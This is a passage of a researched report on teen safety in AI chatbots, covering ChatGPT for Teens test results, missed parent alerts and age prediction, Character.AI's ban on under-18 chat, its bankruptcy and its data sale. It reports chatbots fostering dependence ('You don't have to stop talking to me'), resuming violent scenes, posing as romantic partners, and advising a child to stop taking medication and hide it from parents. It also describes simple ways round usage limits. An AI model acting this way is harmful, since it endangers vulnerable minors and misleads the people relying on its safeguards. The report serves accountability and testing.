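| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| recommended a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| offered at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

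The fall in hotlines is the most alarming figure, but the share of replies with any resource fell by only three percentage points, or about six prompts. Chatbots vary their answers from one attempt to the next, so a difference that small could be chance. Both before and after the launch, about a quarter of the replies lacked any resource, which is more serious than the small decline.

The average also combines changes in opposite directions. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of its replies to prompts about depression before the launch and 3% afterwards. The share fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for drug use. Almost every earlier reply to the 201 prompts also contained a question, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger, but only 13% of the new version's replies did.

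ChatGPT for Teens may not have caused these changes. OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between July and late September, and the test couldn't separate the effects. The institute also didn't measure how closely its raters agreed. That matters little for counting hotlines but more for judging whether a reply was clinically sound or too friendly.

The clinicians judged much of the new version's advice sound, and some of it better than before. ChatGPT refused to help conceal disordered eating, recognised dangerous physical symptoms and repeatedly told the user to involve a parent and see a doctor. Its replies were about half as long as before but used harder words. It refused every request for romantic or sexual role play, as it had before the launch.

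Other protections were weaker. ChatGPT continued some violent scenes immediately after saying it would not, and it sometimes answered as a romantic partner when the tester assumed it was one. Its conversations about friendship had hardly changed since the summer. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it again replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Testers could get around Study Hours by deleting a tag from their message, and quiet hours by changing the time zone on their device.

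### Missing alerts and adult accounts

The institute tested the alerts by creating more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linking each to a parent's. Testers posed as teenagers in crisis for between a few minutes and an hour, explicitly discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert. In the wider test, parents received four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on those subjects, which suggests that OpenAI can meet its target when the system works.

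All four alerts concerned accounts that had discussed sensitive topics for weeks. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. OpenAI gave the institute another explanation, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. A representative said the delay came from checking the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

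OpenAI's explanation accounts for some of the missing alerts, because some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours. The institute's best evidence is the missing alerts on new accounts that had been linked for longer, but it did not say how many of these there were. Comparing the new accounts with the older ones cannot show whether account history or time since linking mattered, because the older accounts had more of both. Either way, the delay is a problem, because a teenager may be in danger on the evening a worried parent sets up the controls, and the parent has little reason to suspect that the alerts aren't working yet. OpenAI has since added a warning to its help page that alerts may take up to a few hours to start.

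The institute also tested whether age prediction would identify a minor. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent them during and after school hours, on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT's replies acknowledged it.

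A handful of accounts is too few to estimate an error rate, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the 12% figure. The system relies partly on long-term patterns, and a week may be too short to estimate a user's age. But OpenAI had promised to choose the teenage version when in doubt, and it should have reason to doubt that a user is an adult when they repeatedly give their age as 13. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026), a member of the institute, argued that OpenAI should identify teenagers much faster or require stronger checks before giving anyone access. He and the institute called on the company to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could show that its protections worked. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI was still offering ChatGPT to teenagers.

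## Character.AI: an end to open-ended chat for under-18s

Meta and OpenAI kept offering teenagers a general assistant and tried to make its replies safer, while Character.AI, which offered little besides open-ended chat, ended that chat for under-18s. On 29 October 2025 it limited them to two hours of open-ended chat a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks and end such chat by 25 November, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

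Teenagers could still read their old chats and make videos, stories and streams with the characters. In Stories, a new guided format, the user chooses characters and sets up a plot. The Kentucky Attorney General, who later sued the company, objected that the ban was incomplete because minors could still use Stories and other features. That is true, but a guided story leaves less room for the kind of relationship that Megan Garcia says her son had with a chatbot. Stories may also appeal less to teenagers, since The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* reports that users had spent little time on anything but chat.

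The company also founded an AI Safety Lab, where it hoped other companies and academics would share research, according to Engadget's *Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots*.

### Why the company went beyond filters

Character.AI said that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). This concern differs from the one behind Meta's topic restrictions. Filters check messages and replies for forbidden material. A chatbot could wish a lonely 14-year-old good night every evening for a year without writing anything a filter should block, and she might still come to prefer it to her friends. Matt Navarra, a social media expert, drew the same conclusion in BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, saying that "filtered chats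 aren't enough when the tech's emotional pull is strong".

Ending chat removes that risk for every minor the company identifies, but it also prevents harmless conversations, such as practising French or inventing a fantasy plot with a character.

The company gave little evidence for its reasoning. Its announcement cited no internal safety research and did not mention the lawsuits, as Futurism pointed out. Minors already had a separate version with stricter filters and fewer characters, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Yet when ParentsTogether Action (2025) tested Character.AI that September with accounts registered to children, it logged 58 instances of harm related to mental health. One chatbot told a supposed child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from their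 parents. The test does not show how often real children would get such replies, but it suggests that the company had to worry about filtering failures as well as emotional attachment.

### Identifying users under 18

The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that fewer than 10% of about 20 million monthly users had declared an age under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. That figure leaves out minors who had claimed to be adults.

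Character.AI therefore built its own age-prediction model. It considers the type of character a person chooses to chat with, along with other data, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age through Persona, the outside firm that OpenAI also uses.

Character.AI's audience makes age prediction difficult. About 52% of its American web visitors were aged 18 to 24, compared with 26% of ChatGPT's, according to figures from the traffic-tracking firm Similarweb cited in Tom Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Those figures exclude under-18s, but they suggest that many adult users are close in age to the teenagers the model has to identify. Mistakes also affect users more than they do on ChatGPT. An adult misclassified as a teenager loses the main reason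 for using Character.AI, but would still have a useful assistant on ChatGPT. A teenager misclassified as an adult gets the adult version of a product that Character.AI itself considers unsuitable for teenagers.

Garcia called the company's plan "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The company named the signals and the outside firm, but it appears never to have published how many minors the model misses, which parents would need to know.

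The Australian findings show how weak the earlier checks were. On 16 October 2025, about two weeks before the ban was announced, eSafety ordered Character.AI and three smaller companion services to describe the safeguards they had in place between July and September. All four had relied on app-store ratings, users' declared ages or both, and eSafety concluded that none had robust age assurance. Character.AI did better on some other measures. It was the only one that directed users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages, and it had 37 people working on safety, while two of the others had no dedicated safety staff.

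Character.AI later told eSafety that it had introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026. The regulator's report also dates the end of under-18 chat in Australia to early 2026, but eSafety's guide to the app gives 25 November 2025, and the regulator does not explain the difference. The ban may have formally begun in November but taken full effect in Australia only when the age checks began. If so, Australian teenagers with false birth dates could have kept chatting for weeks or months after the deadline.

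Since the ban, no one seems to have published an independent test of whether minors can still get into open-ended chat. Without a test like Common Sense Media's of ChatGPT's age prediction, the ban's effect on minors who lie about their age remains unknown.

### The loss of the characters

Some of the ban's supporters worried about teenagers who had grown attached to a character. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned that children "might feel like their best friend just died". In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she said that some suicidal behaviour had followed the abrupt loss of a chatbot, and urged parents to watch for changes in the weeks after 25 November. Sewell Setzer had become despondent after his mother took away his phone as a punishment, and she later saw his state as a mixture of withdrawal and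 grief. His case makes the concern a serious one, though a single case cannot show how common such reactions are or separate the effect of losing a chatbot from other causes.

The time people spent on Character.AI also suggests that some would miss it badly. According to Similarweb, users averaged 26 visits a month and a typical session lasted 18 minutes, which adds up to nearly eight hours a month, compared with little more than one hour for ChatGPT. These figures do not cover under-18s separately, but Tom Jones says the *Wall Street Journal* reported anguish among teenagers who were losing access.

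Character.AI said it had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, announced the change widely and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought this was inadequate and wanted a more gradual reduction, help in reaching clinicians, and advice for parents on recognising dependence. The company did make the reduction more gradual for some of its heaviest young users. They could continue for several weeks after the ban began for others on 25 November, with up to an hour of chat with characters they already knew.

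Halpern asked California's public health department to issue a warning to parents. The department did not tell KQED whether it would. Shortly before the ban, Effie Webb of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had exposed a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In The Spark's *Children and chatbots* (2025), she called the ban "great" for reducing future harm but said it had abruptly cut off vulnerable users. She began investigating withdrawal from chatbots. Nobody appears to have published a study of how the teenagers fared, so it is unclear whether the warnings were right or the company's precautions worked.

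The warnings are a better argument for phasing out open-ended chat carefully than for keeping it. Removing it affects teenagers who are already attached, but keeping it would let more become attached every month.

### Praise, incentives and self-regulation

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families suing chatbot companies, said it was "the only time in 30 years of litigation" that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way. He hoped that other companies would follow and that there would be no more cases. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters three months later, but OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers.

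In 2026 Character.AI settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case that October, after a settlement (Bryan Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). The settlements may have compensated the families, but they mean no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths. Bergman's word "responsibility" therefore describes the change to the product better than it describes any admission about the past.

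Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law Project represents several plaintiffs, called the ban a "good first step". But she said it "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", and pointed out that some adults are vulnerable to them too. Events have largely supported her. Character.AI introduced in-app advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Advertising gives a company a reason to keep people in an app for longer. Anand said the business would become a role-playing platform instead of a companion one, but adults can also grow attached to a devoted character in a role play.

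In 2026 the company also set out measures to protect adults, by directing users who express suicidal thoughts to support and monitoring conversations more closely, as Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. These measures address crises but do little about the slower growth of dependence, which was the company's own reason for removing teenagers.

Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, defended the ban as self-regulation. She compared it to the age ratings that the film and video-game industries give their products, and called it "the kind of decision that the First Amendment encourages". No California law required the ban, which went further than either SB 243 or Adam's Law. But Farley expected more companies to adopt age checks in response to government investigations and public outcry. Andy Burrows, head of the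 Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity named after a 14-year-old who died by suicide, said it had taken "sustained pressure from the media and politicians" to bring about the ban.

The comparison with ratings is also incomplete because anyone can watch a film and judge its rating, but only Character.AI has the data to tell how often its age model is wrong. Regulators can demand such information, as eSafety did. Most of Australia's new codes on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026. Under them, companion chatbots must either avoid generating material such as sexually explicit content or use appropriate age assurance. A company that breaches a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety. Character.AI introduced its Australian checks at about the same time, though the regulator does not say whether the codes prompted them.

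### The bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale or reorganisation of the business. In a statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court application quoted by Bot Mutiny cites high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

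Neither document names the ban as a cause of the failure. Nor do the passages 404 Media quoted from a longer declaration by Colin Adams, who had replaced Anand as chief executive. "Regulatory engagement" might include the cost of age checks, but the quoted passages do not make that connection.

They do describe losses that began well before the ban. Adams wrote that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times". It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing, about $7 million a month, and another $19.7 million on pay and benefits. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) instead says that monthly revenue exceeded $5.3 million. Whichever is right, the company was still losing $8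 million to $9 million a month in August.

According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company said that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The ban could have increased losses by driving away young subscribers and reducing advertising. It could also have reduced them, because the company pays for the computing power behind every conversation and many of the teenagers probably paid nothing. The published figures do not separate minors from adults, so they don't show which effect was larger. Other companies therefore have no good reason to treat the bankruptcy as proof that excluding minors is unaffordable.

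### The sale of the accounts

The bankruptcy put users' conversations up for sale along with the platform. According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), Character.AI had more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Its $10 million offer placed no limits on how it could use or resell the data. The judge allowed the bid to open the auction only if Character.AI revealed who was behind it. The backer was the investment firm Octave Advisors.

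Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They asked the court to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from any sale, and argued that no buyer should receive the platform without the safeguards that state laws on companion chatbots require.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The terms exclude under-18 accounts and associated data from the sale to Smirks and Pangs, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This at least partly meets one of the attorneys general's main demands. The court still has to approve the sales, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

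The exclusion depends on the same age assurance as the ban. If Character.AI treats a 15-year-old as an adult, that user's chats will presumably go to the buyer with the other adult accounts. The announcement also does not say what happens to chats that people wrote before turning 18, which the attorneys general had specifically wanted to protect. It promises that existing users will keep access to their accounts and chat histories, but teenagers whose accounts are not transferred may lose the old chats that the company let them keep in 2025.

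The buyer will also get the AI models. Character.AI says it trains them on users' interactions, and Bryan Jones argues that deleting minors' chats would not remove what the models had learned from those chats. He cites a 2022 order that required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy algorithms built with young children's personal information. The attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, but the announced terms do not exclude them.

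Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. In its announcement, the company did not say whether those standards include the ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. Adam's Law will restrict companion chatbots for children without prohibiting them, so it would not stop a new owner from letting teenagers use open-ended chat again.
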